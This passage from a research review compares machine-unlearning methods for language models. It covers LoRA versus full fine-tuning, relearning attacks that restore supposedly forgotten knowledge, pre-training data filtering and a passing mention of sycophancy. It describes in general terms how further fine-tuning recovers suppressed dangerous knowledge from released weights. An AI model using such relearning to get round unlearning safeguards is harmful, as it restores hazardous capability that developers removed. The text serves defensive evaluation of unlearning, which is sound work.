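Knowledge that an adapter seemed to remove might return because the LoRA module is too small to erase it, or because fine-tuning of any size tends to suppress information without erasing it.

A small module can limit forgetting, but it also protects other knowledge. When Toufikuzzaman and colleagues replaced LoRA with full fine-tuning on MUSE Books, the score for recalling material the model was meant to forget fell from 0.110 to 0.002, and the score for retained knowledge fell from 0.658 to 0.306. *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) reports a similar drop in retained knowledge for a method that trains a model to say "I don't know". Its scores on the retain set were about 0.1 or lower with full fine-tuning, compared with 0.55 to 0.73 with LoRA. The MUSE experiment changed one design choice at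 a time, so full fine-tuning probably ran at learning rates chosen for LoRA, which may have made the damage worse.

Larger updates do not reliably prevent relearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* tested three methods that update all the weights, and later training restored forgotten material in all three. PDU, which doesn't use LoRA, lost nearly as much of its score as BLADE. *SoK* describes a further sign of suppression. After gradient ascent, a model that answered full questions incorrectly could still answer correctly when given only part of the question.

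Yin and colleagues blame the forget loss. Many forget losses stop changing the model once the correct token has become unlikely, while the retain loss keeps pulling the model back. On top of each of the fourteen methods, they trained a rank-32 LoRA module with a loss that continues to lower the token's probability. The average overlap with correct answers after relearning fell from 0.41 to 0.18, so a small module can make forgetting harder to reverse. But 0.18 is far below the retrained model's 0.38, and the score for retained knowledge fell from 0.27 to 0.11, so some of the resistance to relearning may come from damage to the model.

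BLADE's loss also stops acting on a token once the model is uncertain enough about it, which protects the rest of the model. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues suspect that this leaves too little margin to keep the model from relearning what was removed.

These comparisons suggest that general suppression is more likely to be the main cause, though too small a module could contribute. They do not isolate the effect of module size, because the methods also differ in their loss functions or learning rates. LUNE compared modules of different ranks but did not test relearning. A cleaner test would use the same loss function at several ranks and with full fine-tuning, each at its own best learning rate. It would stop every run when the model had lost the same amount of the knowledge it was meant to keep, then apply the same relearning test.

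### Filtering the training data instead

A developer who plans to publish a model's weights can leave dangerous material out of pre-training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training intended to restore the missing knowledge, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pre-training withstood. A filtered model never learned the material, so an attacker has to teach it the subject instead of recovering suppressed knowledge. Enough training could still do that, and the model can also use information in its prompt.

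Developers have to decide what to filter before pre-training starts, and if they discover a problem later, they have to pre-train again. Another option is to train a fresh model to imitate the unlearned one. Sondej and colleagues say this is effective but takes about as much compute as pre-training. Filtering also works best on material in recognisable documents, such as papers on a dangerous virus. For a tendency such as sycophancy, changing the model after pre-training may be the only practical choice.

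If an existing model's weights will stay private and the developer only needs to stop certain answers, a LoRA module may be enough. If the weights will be public, an edit to the backbone that has passed a relearning test is a better choice, especially for factual knowledge. If a law or contract requires removing the data's influence, retraining without the data is the safest course, because none of these tests can prove that the influence is gone.
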